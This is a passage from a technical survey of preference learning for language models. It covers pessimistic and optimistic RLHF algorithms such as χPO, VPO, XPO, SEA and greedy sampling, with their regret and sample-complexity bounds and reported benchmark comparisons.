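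The first term is the error in judging the target policy, the second is the loss from regularizing the learned policy, and the third is the remaining overestimate of the learned policy. Choosing β = s/√C(π*) makes all three the same size, so about C(π*)·log|Π|/ε² comparisons are enough, apart from the factors of M and R_max. This choice requires knowing the coverage value C(π*), which is unknown in advance. Setting β = s removes that requirement, but the error then grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

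The bound is numerically vacuous. With R_max = 2, M = 4 and InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, s is about 3.8 even if log(|Π|/δ) is only 10, but no policy can fall short by more than 2. The exponential factor comes from the difficulty of measuring large reward gaps, which χPO does not reduce. The theorem is useful because it shows that the error depends on the coverage of one policy.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference from DPO with a prompt that has four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, with reward ½, half the time. Two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, each have probability 1/(2n). The fourth response has reward 0 and the remaining probability. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the fit can assign the higher reward to the bad one. No method can then find the best response,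 but a conservative method could still match the safe response.

If β is at most 1/(2 log n), DPO gives the bad response so often that its loss does not shrink as n grows. With β of order 1/√n, χPO comes within order 1/√n of the safe response. DPO would avoid this failure with a slightly larger β of 1/log n, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder example in which no β gives DPO a comparable rate.

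Single-policy coverage, where the data need to cover only the best policy, is enough if we assume that a reward function explains the preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy from such coverage alone.

### A supervised loss as pessimism

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) implements pessimism by choosing the policy against an adversarial reward function. With κ as the weight of the adversarial part, it solves

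max over π, min over r of { κ·[ E_π r − E_base r − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + Loss(r) },

where Loss(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss and E_base is an average over a fixed baseline policy. The adversary looks for rewards that fit the comparisons well but make π look no better than the baseline. A high score for y4 on the strength of one lucky win would not survive, because lowering it barely worsens the fit. This resembles the search through plausible rewards by Zhu and colleagues, with a penalty for poor fit in place of a hard boundary.

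Exchanging the maximum and the minimum simplifies the problem. For a fixed r, the best policy is the Gibbs policy, and the bracket equals −β·E_base[log(π/π_ref)] because the log Z terms cancel. The objective becomes DPO's loss plus κβ times the negative log-likelihood of responses from the baseline policy. The second term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, which developers often add to DPO anyway. It penalizes shifting probability from common responses to a rare one.

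The proofs that DPO with a supervised loss needs only single-policy coverage assume a convexity condition that Huang and colleagues consider unrealistic for language models. They prove that without this condition, the method can fail on the same kind of problem where DPO fails. χPO doesn't need the condition, but it does assume that the policy class contains the right policy.

### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

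The bounds so far concern the expected reward. Maximizing the KL-penalized objective at a fixed β can take far fewer samples. The shortfall in that objective is proportional to the squared reward error, as in the comparison of DPO with two-stage training, so reducing it to ε takes about 1/(βε) samples instead of 1/ε². For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring coverage and constant factors.

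Earlier proofs of the faster rate needed all-policy coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove it under single-policy coverage. Their algorithm fits a reward function, subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each response's score, and returns the Gibbs policy for the reduced scores.

A short calculation shows what pessimism contributes. Let b(y) be the amount by which the reduced score lies below the true reward, and write E for an average over the true Gibbs policy. The shortfall in the penalized objective is exactly

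−β log E[ e^(−b/β) ] − E_π̂[b].

The first term is at most E[b]. The second average, over the learned policy, equals E[b·e^(−b/β)] / E[e^(−b/β)]. If b is never negative, the denominator is at most 1, so this average is at least E[b − b²/β]. The shortfall is therefore at most E[b²]/β, which depends only on responses that the target policy gives. If the score overrates y4 by 3 and β is 0.1, e^(−b/β) is about 10¹³ for y4, so the denominator may exceed 1 and the bound no longer follows.

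Zhao and colleagues measure coverage by how much two candidate reward functions can disagree about a response, relative to their average disagreement over the data. With a single prompt and a separate reward for each response, this ratio is one divided by the response's probability under the reference policy. In the toy example with y4, the ratio averages about 5.6 over the Gibbs policy at β = 1, but its maximum over all responses is 1,000. Replacing all-policy with single-policy coverage therefore reduces the required number of samples by a factor of nearly 180.

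They also prove a lower bound of the same form on the number of samples required, proportional to coverage divided by βε. The two bounds don't match exactly, because the lower one measures coverage by the largest probability ratio, and in general neither measure bounds the other up to a constant. The main theorem is about numerical rewards, and the paper extends it to comparisons.

For penalties such as the χ²-divergence, whose defining function curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, Zhao and colleagues reach the 1/ε rate with no coverage condition and no pessimism. Poor coverage still matters because the policy that is optimal under a χ² penalty stays close to the data, which makes it easier to learn but may give it a lower reward than π*. The loss is at most of order β·C(π*), as in the bound for χPO. Reducing it to ε requires β = ε/C(π*), and 1/(βε) then becomes C(π*)/ε²,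 the same rate as before.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that a policy optimized on n training prompts has a shortfall of order 1/√n on the KL-penalized objective when evaluated on new prompts. They assume that rewards are linear and that the training prompts gradually cover the feature space. They also assume that the true rewards are available, so the result does not cover errors in learning from comparisons. For stochastic gradient ascent, the bound has a further term of order T^(−1/8) after T steps, so halving that term takes 256 times as many steps.

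### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The win rates below are percentages averaged over three training seeds, and an epoch is one pass through the comparisons.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
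| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally well at DPO's standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch. χPO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker, as the theory predicts, because DPO then optimizes for badly estimated rewards. At β = 0.005, DPO's performance collapses, while χPO still wins about half its comparisons.

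The experiment is better evidence that χPO is robust than that it reaches a higher peak win rate. At the same β, χPO has the stronger penalty because it adds the χ² term to the KL term, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy. A fairer test would tune β and training time separately for each method. DPO's best reported result is within a percentage point of χPO's, and DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch, so stopping early might have improved it further. Huang and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

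Song and colleagues found that HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO on the same summarization task, with GPT-4 as the judge, and a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy. HyPO also did better on general chat benchmarks. These results support their explanation that DPO suffers from not controlling responses outside its dataset. They do not test pessimism, because HyPO penalizes divergence without estimating uncertainty about rewards.

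## Choosing which comparisons to collect

With a fixed dataset, the safe way to handle a lucky win like y4's is to avoid y4. A learner that can request new comparisons can do better by having people compare y4 with y2 again. After ten new comparisons, there is only about a 1 in 35 chance that y4 has won more than it has lost. But a language model can produce far more doubtful responses than anyone could pay people to judge, so the learner has to choose which pairs to have people compare.

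### Optimism and √T regret

The standard rule in bandit theory is *optimism*. The learner scores each action by the top of its plausible range of reward and takes the action with the highest score. It earns a high reward if that score is right; otherwise, the observed reward narrows the range and the learner moves on to other actions.

A duel reveals no rewards, so a dueling-bandit algorithm has to work with plausible ranges for reward gaps. An algorithm Saha published in 2021 discards every response whose estimated reward is below another's by more than the margin of error in the estimated gap between them. It then asks the judge to compare the pair of remaining responses with the largest margin of error.

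With high probability, the best response y* survives this filter. Any other survivor y trails y* by at most the margin w(y, y*) in the estimates, and so by at most 2w(y, y*) in truth. The judge compares the pair of survivors with the largest margin, so the regret in each round is at most twice that margin. The comparison also shrinks the pair's margin, so the same uncertainty can't keep causing large regret.

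If rewards are linear in d features, the margin is f·√(uᵀV⁻¹u), the same form as the error bound for maximum likelihood. Here V is the sum of the matrices ΔΔᵀ instead of their average, so f stays at order √d as data accumulate. Whichever pairs the algorithm picks, the values of uᵀV⁻¹u add up to at most about 2d·log T over T rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their square roots add up to at most about √(2dT·log T). Multiplying by f gives total regret of order d√T, ignoring logarithms and the factor for large reward gaps.

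For a language model, it is not feasible to list the responses that have not been ruled out or to construct margins of error. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) notes that these margins are extremely difficult to construct for arbitrary neural networks.

### Optimism as a term in the loss

Three methods that appeared in May 2024 get around this by changing the training loss. Cen, Mei and colleagues call theirs VPO. It fits the reward by minimizing

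Loss(r) − α·J*(r),

where Loss(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss, J*(r) is the value of the best policy if r were the true reward, and α > 0 sets the strength of the optimism. Where the data have measured a reward well, changing it costs a lot of likelihood. Where data are scarce, a high reward costs little and raises J*, so the fit becomes optimistic there.

Comparisons do not determine the level of the rewards, so the fit could raise J* without limit by adding a constant to all of them. To prevent this, VPO requires the average reward under a chosen *calibration policy*, π_cal, to be zero. That condition also simplifies the loss. By the formula behind DPO, r(x, y) equals β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x), where π_r is the Gibbs policy for r, and J*(r) is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. Averaging r over the calibration policy gives zero, which leaves

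J*(r) = −β · E_cal[ log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ].

VPO can therefore train the policy directly by minimizing DPO's loss plus αβ · E_cal[log π(y|x)]. The added term lowers the probability of the calibration policy's typical responses, which pushes the policy toward other responses. With the opposite sign, the term is the same supervised loss that provided pessimism for fixed datasets, and VPO uses that version when no new labels are available.

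In the toy example with y1, y2 and y3, suppose that nobody has judged any responses yet, the calibration policy is the reference policy, β is 0.1 and rewards can differ by at most 2. Without the bonus, training stays at the reference policy, which gives y3 10% of the time. The optimistic fit gives the top score to y3 alone because that produces the largest J* (1.57, compared with 1.28 for y2 alone and 0.75 for y1 alone). The resulting policy gives y3 almost every time. At β = 1, the penalty for relying on a rare response is larger, and the optimistic fit gives the top score to y2 instead.

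If rewards are linear in d features, with a parameter vector of length at most C, and the calibration policy is the reference policy, VPO's KL-regularized regret is at most of order

e^(2C + C/β) · √(dT),

up to logarithms. The growth with T matches that of ordinary optimistic bandit algorithms, but at C = 1 and β = 0.1 the exponential factor is about 163,000. Even if all other constants equal 1, the bound allows an average loss of 1 per round until T reaches about 26 billion times d.

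Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add nearly the same term to DPO's loss. Their algorithm, XPO, compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy in each round. The added term is α times the sum of log π(ỹ) over all the reference responses ỹ drawn so far. Their analysis treats each token as an action and covers any decision process in which only the starting state is random. It assumes that the policy class Π contains the optimal regularized policy and that |log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V_max/β. With high probability, the best policy found in T rounds then falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

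(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log|Π| / T ),

again up to logarithms. C_cov is the *coverability* of the policy class, which is the lowest value that the coverage measure could take if the data came from an ideal distribution. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls it best-case coverage. For unrestricted policies over y1 to y4, the ideal distribution is uniform and C_cov is 4, while the coverage of the reference policy is 1,000 because it gives y4 so rarely.

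XPO's bound therefore does not get worse when the reference policy almost never gives the best response, and it has no factor exponential in 1/β. But C_cov can be as large as the number of possible responses unless the policy class is restrictive. The theorem also assumes exact minimization of a nonconvex loss, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to become harder as β shrinks.

They also prove that without a bonus, exploration can fail. Online DPO repeatedly draws two responses from the current policy, gets a label and retrains. For any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with only two responses in which, with constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01 that is about 134,000 rounds, although at β = 0.05 it is only 6. The failure occurs because the reference policy gives the better response so rarely that it never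 comes up. To last 134,000 rounds, the example needs a reference policy that gives this response no more than about once in that many tries. (With better reference policies, sampling from the current policy can be enough.)

The third method, SELM, by Zhang and co-authors, uses a similar bonus. Xie and colleagues wrote that it had no guarantee on the number of samples, but later work attributes √T regret to it, with an exponential factor.

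### Comparisons that settle nothing

A bonus can direct the policy toward uncertain responses without resolving the uncertainty, because a comparison measures only the difference in reward between its two responses. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that VPO can fail in this way. Their example has three actions, a0, a1 and a2, with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy and VPO's initial policy are both uniform, and the calibration policy always gives a0.

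VPO measures rewards relative to a0. Suppose the first comparison is between a1 and a2, or between one of them and itself. The gaps between a0 and the other two actions are then unknown, and the optimistic guess is that a0 is as bad as possible. VPO therefore gives a0 a reward of 0 and gives whichever of a1 and a2 looks better a reward of R_max, the highest allowed. The new policy chooses a0 with probability below e^(−R_max/β).

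VPO draws both responses in the next comparison from this policy. It nearly always compares a1 and a2 again, which gives no information about a0, so VPO keeps its optimistic guess. The first pair excludes a0 with probability 4/9. If it does, a0 stays out of every comparison for ½·e^(R_max/β) rounds with probability at least 1/e. So with probability at least 4/(9e), or about 0.16, VPO's policy remains at least 1/2 below the optimum in all of those rounds after the first. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds without any information about a0, the best of the three actions.

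This is consistent with VPO's theorem, whose bound contains e^(C/β). It shows that the exponential factor reflects a real weakness of the algorithm, not just a loose proof. The example is somewhat contrived, since it requires R_max/β to be at least 3 and the calibration policy to give a0 more than half the time while the reference policy is uniform. It therefore does not cover the natural choice of calibrating with the reference policy. Drawing both responses from the current policy is still risky, because once the policy has concentrated on one response, most comparisons pair that response with itself. Xie and colleagues warn that this kind of sampling can fail at small β even when the reference policy has good coverage.

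XPO avoids the problem by drawing one response from the reference policy, but always comparing against the same policy has its own weakness. In Li and Yan's second example, responses a0, a1 and a2 have rewards of 0, R_max and R_max − 2. The reference policy gives a1 and a2 with probability 1/κ each and a0 otherwise. If κ is large, nearly every comparison is against a0, which almost always loses to both a1 and a2. The labels then fail to show that a1 is better than a2, although a1 would win 88% of direct comparisons between them.

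Li and Yan prove that, for β ≤ 1, this sampling scheme has at least a 1/64 probability of staying at least 0.01 below the optimum for min(κ, ½·e^(R_max)) rounds. For R_max = 10 and κ = 1,000, that is 1,000 rounds. The theorem's constants understate the loss. While every label favors the current policy's response, the optimistic fit gives a1 and a2 the same score, and at β = 0.1 the resulting policy is about 0.93 below the optimum. Li and Yan's result applies to XPO's default version. Xie and colleagues state that their guarantee also holds for some changing opponents, such as a policy chosen at random from all previous ones.

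### Changing the opponent

To remedy this, Li and Yan compare successive policies. Each round draws one response from the current policy and one from the policy before it, and the next optimistic fit uses the current policy for calibration. In the first example, once the policy favors a1 and a2, the fit measures rewards relative to them. The optimistic guess is now that a0 is much better than a1 and a2, so the next policy chooses a0, and the judge compares it with one of them.

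For a bandit with A actions and no prompts, they prove a regret bound of order

κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in A, R_max and log T, plus a term that grows at most polylogarithmically with T. In general, κ limits how much less often the reference policy may give a clearly better action than a worse one. At β = 0.1 and κ = 1,000, the factor κ^β is only 2. Li and Yan describe the algorithm as the first for online RLHF with regret polynomial in all parameters.

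The drawback is slower improvement. At β = 0 the exponent is 1/2, as in the earlier bounds, but at β = 1 it is 2/3, so halving the average loss takes eight times as many rounds instead of four. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without the exponential factors must improve more slowly. According to the monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the exponent reflects the trade-off between maximizing reward and the strength of the KL penalty. The KL penalty made learning faster with fixed data, so it would be surprising if slower rates were unavoidable here. Li and Yan leave open whether their rate is optimal. Extending the result to prompts is also an open problem, and a bound that is polynomial in A is too large to be useful when A is the number of possible texts.

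Changing the opponent can also remove the factor e^(2R_max), which comes from converting win rates into rewards. SE-POPO, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, applies optimism to a policy's win rate against an opponent instead of its reward, and it periodically replaces the opponent with the policy it has just learned. Each new opponent is nearly as good as the responses it faces, which keeps win rates near one half, where they are most sensitive to differences in reward. The policy can cover a wide range of rewards over several such stages, and the number of comparisons grows only polynomially with R_max. Whether the growth is exponential therefore depends on how the learner chooses comparisons, although Xie and colleagues had called exponential dependence on R_max "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model".

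### Does the bonus have any effect?

Li, Oh and Li (2025) make a more basic objection in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They prove that with a KL penalty, adding the bonus −κ·J*(r) to the reward model's loss does not change the resulting policies. Here κ is now the weight of the bonus. For several other penalties, they find that the bonus discourages exploration by favoring responses that the reference policy already gives often.

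The result for the KL penalty depends on how one fixes the level of the rewards. J* is the average of β log Z, so raising all rewards on a prompt equally increases the bonus without changing the gaps between them. Writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) instead makes log Z always zero and the bonus constant. VPO rules out both possibilities by requiring the average reward under the calibration policy to be zero, so the proof does not seem to apply to VPO as published.

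VPO passes the test for optimism that Li and colleagues propose. The test requires a bonus to push a response's probability up more strongly, or down less strongly, the less often past policies have given that response. Li and colleagues use the reference policy as a stand-in for past policies. If VPO uses the reference policy for calibration, the derivative of its bonus with respect to π(y) is −αβ·π_ref(y)/π(y), so the bonus pushes down least on the responses that the reference policy gives least often.

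The objection still matters to developers, because adding J* to an ordinary reward model's loss without fixing the level of the rewards may produce no exploration. Li and colleagues' alternative, GEB, builds into the reward a term that depends on the reference policy, which makes the bonus optimistic for a family of penalties. They report that its best version outperforms several existing bonuses, including those of XPO and VPO.

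### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, explores through random sampling rather than an exploration bonus. The learner maintains a probability distribution over reward functions, given the comparisons so far. It samples one function from this distribution and acts as if it were the true reward. The probability of selecting a response therefore equals the current probability that the response is best.

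Suppose y4's estimated reward is 1 below y3's, and the uncertainty about the difference is normal with a standard error of 1. A learner that uses only the estimate never chooses y4 over y3, while an optimistic learner that adds two standard errors to the estimated difference always does. Thompson sampling chooses y4 over y3 about 16% of the time. If more data reduce the standard error to 0.3, that falls to about once in 2,300 rounds.

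Worst-case bounds are harder to prove for plain Thompson sampling than for optimistic methods, because the learner may sample pessimistic reward functions too often. *Feel-good Thompson sampling* corrects this by giving extra weight to reward functions under which some action has a high reward. VPO applies the same idea to a single fitted reward function instead of a probability distribution. Li, Zhao and Gu adapted feel-good Thompson sampling to contextual dueling bandits in 2024 and proved regret of order d√T for linear rewards, up to logarithmic factors.

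Liu and colleagues choose the second response differently depending on whether users or paid annotators are judging. For a live service, their algorithm picks both responses by Thompson sampling, drawing two plausible reward functions and showing the best response under each. For paid annotators, it picks the first response the same way, but the second is the response whose predicted probability of losing to the first varies most across the plausible reward functions.

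Their practical version, SEA, replaces each impossible step with an approximation:

- An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen transformer stands in for the distribution over reward functions. Each network starts from different weights, and a penalty keeps it near them so that the ensemble stays diverse. Drawing a reward function means picking one of the networks at random.
- Instead of searching all possible texts, SEA samples a set of candidates from the current policy and selects from those.
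- SEA trains the policy with DPO or a similar loss on the new labels, mixed with extra comparisons that the ensemble labels itself.

With these approximations, SEA has no regret bound. It also can't explore responses that the policy never produces as candidates.

### Asking about the most uncertain pair

A learner that only needs to learn the reward function can ignore reward and pick the pair whose outcome it is least sure about, as active preference optimization (APO) does (Das et al., 2024). In the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons, 990 compared y2 with y1 and only 10 compared y3 with y2, so the second gap had a standard error of about 0.7. Always picking the gap with the larger error would split the labels evenly and bring both errors to about 0.10. That is slightly higher than the first gap's original 0.07, but the fit would almost never rank y3 below y2.

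"Least sure" must mean uncertainty about the reward, which more labels can reduce. When two responses are equally good, each vote is equally likely to go either way, no matter how well the learner knows their rewards. SEA's ensemble separates uncertainty about the reward from this randomness in the votes, since its networks' predictions differ only where labels are lacking.

Neural dueling bandits extend uncertainty-based selection to nonlinear rewards by using a neural network's gradients as features in the margin of error. ActiveDPO (2025) applies this approach to the language model's own implicit reward, so it needs no separate reward model. APL (Muldrew et al., 2024) also uses the implicit reward, but selects pairs by the gap between the two responses' rewards.

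Selecting comparisons purely by uncertainty wastes labels when many uncertain responses are clearly bad. The exact reward of a response matters little if the response is certainly worse than another one. Thompson sampling and optimism avoid most of these comparisons because they select responses that might be the best.

### Savings in experiments

Most of the language-model tests were much less interactive than the theory assumes, and in all the tests below, other models supplied the labels. The bounds in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors.

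| Algorithm | Main assumption | Guarantee | Language-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Rewards linear in d features | Regret e^(2C + C/β)·√(dT) | PaLM 2 and 7-billion-parameter Zephyr |
| XPO | Policy class contains the optimum | Shortfall (V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C_cov·log\|Π\|/T) | 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, three rounds |
| Li and Yan's algorithm | A actions, no prompts | Regret κ^β·T^((β+1)/(β+2)) times a polynomial | None |
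| SE-POPO | Bradley–Terry preferences | Samples polynomial in R_max | Three rounds, against DPO and XPO |
| SEA | None | None | Pythia with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, fully online |

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, each with a large batch of pairs that a preference model labeled. They compared XPO with the same procedure without the bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, XPO's length-adjusted win rate after the third round was 29.35%, against 27.33% without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, XPO scored 27.2, against 24.9 without the bonus. After the first round, XPO had been slightly behind on both. Training with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so the third-round gains could be noise.

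A simpler form of exploration did about as well as XPO, though it generated four times as many responses. An existing model, trained from the same starting point on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

Cen, Mei and colleagues tested VPO on simulated bandits with 10 and 50 actions. With a suitable α, it had slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. They then trained PaLM2-XXS, a small Google model, to summarize Reddit posts, using the larger PaLM2-XS as the labeler. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher.

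A test on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, with labels from a reward model called PairRM, showed almost no difference between VPO and DPO. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.15% for VPO and 22.19% for DPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, VPO scored 7.61 and DPO scored 7.46. The DPO figures came from an earlier paper, not from a new run alongside VPO.

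Chen and colleagues ran SE-POPO, XPO and DPO for three rounds with the same code except for the bonus. They chose the bonus weights by performance on AlpacaEval, so results on that benchmark are somewhat optimistic. Over the three rounds, the weights were 0.1, 0.05 and 0 for SE-POPO and 0.001, 0.0005 and 0 for XPO. Both methods therefore trained with the ordinary DPO loss in the last round, and any lasting benefit from the bonus had to come from the first two. Chen and colleagues also note that SE-POPO and the baselines can get worse on some benchmarks as training continues.

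Dwaracherla and co-authors (2024) were among the first to apply Thompson sampling to language models. For each prompt, they drew two reward functions to choose the pair of responses to compare. They used the labels to improve a reward model but left the language model unchanged. Liu and colleagues reproduced this design with a 1-billion-parameter model, using the reward model to pick the best of several responses. Performance stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the unchanged language model did not generate better responses to pick from.

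SEA also updates the policy, and its results are the clearest evidence in these tests that choosing comparisons saves labels. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with a reward model as the labeler, and updated the policy continually instead of in three large rounds. To reach a given win rate, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as online DPO comparing two ordinary samples from the current policy. SEA did better than offline and plain online training at all three model sizes and with all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC).

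The same study compared rules for choosing the pair. Selecting two responses that were both likely to be good gave the best responses during training, as a live service would want, but it was the least efficient way to improve the final policy. Selecting purely by uncertainty was more efficient, and Thompson sampling with an uncertain second response was the most efficient. These results fit the distinction between users and paid annotators.

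Part of SEA's advantage comes from extra comparisons that its ensemble labels itself, rather than from its choice of which pairs to send for labeling. When Liu and colleagues removed those extra comparisons, SEA still beat online DPO, but by less. SEA also generates and scores many candidates for each pair it submits, so it uses fewer labels but more computation.

The labels in these runs were also less noisy than human labels, because the reward model always ranks a given pair the same way. One label is enough to establish its ranking of a pair, whereas human labelers often disagree. With human labels, every method would need more comparisons, and the savings could be larger or smaller than two- to fivefold.

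Liu and colleagues also ran XPO and APL in the fully online setting, which is closer than three large batches to the setting of XPO's theorem. XPO ended slightly ahead of online DPO at 1 billion parameters but fell behind at the larger sizes. APL needed far fewer labels than online DPO at 1 billion parameters, but at 6.9 billion the two were almost the same.

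## Why sampling from the current policy can be enough

In the experiments with exploration bonuses, adding optimism to online DPO made little reliable difference. The KL penalty may explain this, because it ensures that small errors in the reward estimate cause little regret and keeps the policy random enough to continue trying responses that currently look second-best. Since 2024, several papers have used these two effects to prove regret bounds that grow like log T instead of √T. The later ones prove such bounds for *greedy sampling*, which draws responses from the Gibbs policy of the current reward estimate and adds no bonus for uncertainty.

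### Small reward errors cost little

On the KL-penalized objective, any policy π̂ falls short of the Gibbs policy π_β by exactly β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_β). Suppose π̂ is the Gibbs policy of an estimated reward r̂, and write err(y) = r̂(y) − r(y). Then

π̂(y) ∝ π_β(y) · exp( err(y)/β ).

The KL divergence is zero when err is zero and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term in err. Expanding to second order gives

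shortfall ≈ Var(err) / (2β),

with the variance taken over responses from π_β. Only the variance matters, because an equal error on every response leaves the policy unchanged. For errors of any size, there is an exact formula. If Var_s is the variance under the Gibbs policy of the intermediate reward r + s·err, then

shortfall = (1/β) ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(err) ds.

In the toy example at β = 1, overrating y3 by 0.4 causes a loss of 0.019, compared with 0.0047 for an error of 0.2 and 0.0011 for an error of 0.1. Halving the error reduces the loss by a factor of about four.

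Ordinary regret has no such reduction. A policy that always gives the top-scoring response loses nothing if the errors are too small to change the ranking. But in the worst case, the true gap between the best response and another is slightly smaller than the error, so the policy picks the wrong response and loses almost as much as the error.

This difference changes how regret grows. After t rounds, a typical estimation error is of order 1/√t. Over T rounds, the sum of the 1/√t values grows like 2√T, while the sum of their squares grows like log T. For 10,000 rounds, the sums are about 200 and 10.

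### From optimism to greedy sampling

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, used this quadratic relationship to show that the number of samples can grow like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Their algorithm works in two stages. It first collects feedback on responses from the reference policy and fits a reward, then collects more feedback on responses from the resulting Gibbs policy. For N candidate reward functions, the number of samples needed is of order

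max( D²/β², 1/(βε) ) · log N,

where D² is the largest value, over all responses, of the disagreement ratio that measured coverage for fixed datasets. In the toy example with the rare response y4, it is 1,000. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the maximum is 100,000. If coverage multiplied the second term instead, the result would be a million. The second stage therefore reduces the cost of poor coverage without using any exploration bonus, although the guarantee still requires the reference policy to cover every response.

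In 2025, the same group removed the coverage requirement by adding optimism. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound of order

η · d_E · log(N·T/δ).

Here η = 1/β, and d_E is the *eluder dimension*, which measures how often a candidate function that fits the past observations can still mispredict a new one. It is about d·log T for linear rewards with d features.

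Earlier analyses of optimistic algorithms obtained only √T regret because they bounded the loss by how much the algorithm overestimates the value of its own policy, which is proportional to the error. They discarded the margin by which that policy scores higher than the optimal policy on the overestimated objective. This margin reduces the loss, and keeping it in the analysis leaves only a squared error.

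The exact formula above averages the squared error over an intermediate policy, but the learner's data come from the policies it has actually used. Optimism, which means using a reward estimate that is never too low, resolves this mismatch. Moving from the true reward towards such an estimate shifts probability to overrated responses, so the average squared error is largest under the learner's own policy.

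Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the KL penalty can make optimism unnecessary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does the normalizing constant Z. Every Gibbs policy therefore gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does. At β = 0.1, a response that the reference policy gives once in a million tries has a probability of at most about 2% under the optimal policy. At β = 1, it can reach only about three in a million. A rare response will therefore either turn up through ordinary sampling or remain too rare under the optimal policy to matter much.

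Their algorithm draws one response from the current Gibbs policy and the other from the reference policy, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and repeats. It achieves regret of order log T under the Bradley–Terry model, but with an additional factor exponential in η.

In a simulation with six actions and linear rewards at η = 1, greedy sampling and optimism performed similarly, with slightly higher regret for greedy sampling. However, no Gibbs policy in this setting can change a response's probability by more than a factor of 2.7, so every policy explores almost as much as the reference policy. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how the two methods compare under weak penalties.

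### A three-step proof

The bound for greedy sampling still contained the eluder dimension, which can be very large for flexible reward models. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removed this dimension from the bound. The proof is short and is easiest to follow when the learner observes a noisy reward for each response instead of a comparison. In round t, the algorithm fits r̂_t to the past rewards by least squares and samples a response from the Gibbs policy π_t of that estimate.

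1. **Bound the loss by a squared error.** The shortfall in round t is at most η·S_t, where S_t is the mean squared error of r̂_t under an intermediate Gibbs policy.
2. **Relate that error to the data.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared errors of r̂_t under the t − 1 earlier policies add up to at most 72·log(2NT³/δ). The intermediate policy can't give any response more than e^(2η) times as often as an earlier policy did, because both are within a factor of e^η of the reference policy. Averaging over the earlier rounds gives S_t ≤ 72·e^(2η)·log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).
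3. **Add up the rounds.** The sum of 1/(t − 1) up to round T is at most 1 + log T.

The total regret is therefore of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N·T/δ).

The bound for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model has the same order. The number of candidate reward functions enters only through its logarithm, so even 10¹⁰⁰ candidates contribute a factor of about 230.

The factor e^(2η) is needed because a policy may almost stop giving a response whose estimated reward is too low. The comparison algorithm is partly protected against this because one response in each pair always comes from the reference policy. The data-weighted squared error of the reward gaps is therefore at least the variance of the reward error under the reference policy. Step 2 then only has to compare the intermediate policy with the reference policy, and the exponential factor can be replaced by the largest ratio of the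 intermediate policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. In the toy example this ratio can't exceed 10, however small β is, because the reference policy gives each response at least 10% of the time. The replacement helps less for a language model. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the ratio could be as large as about 10³⁰.

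### Greedy sampling against optimism

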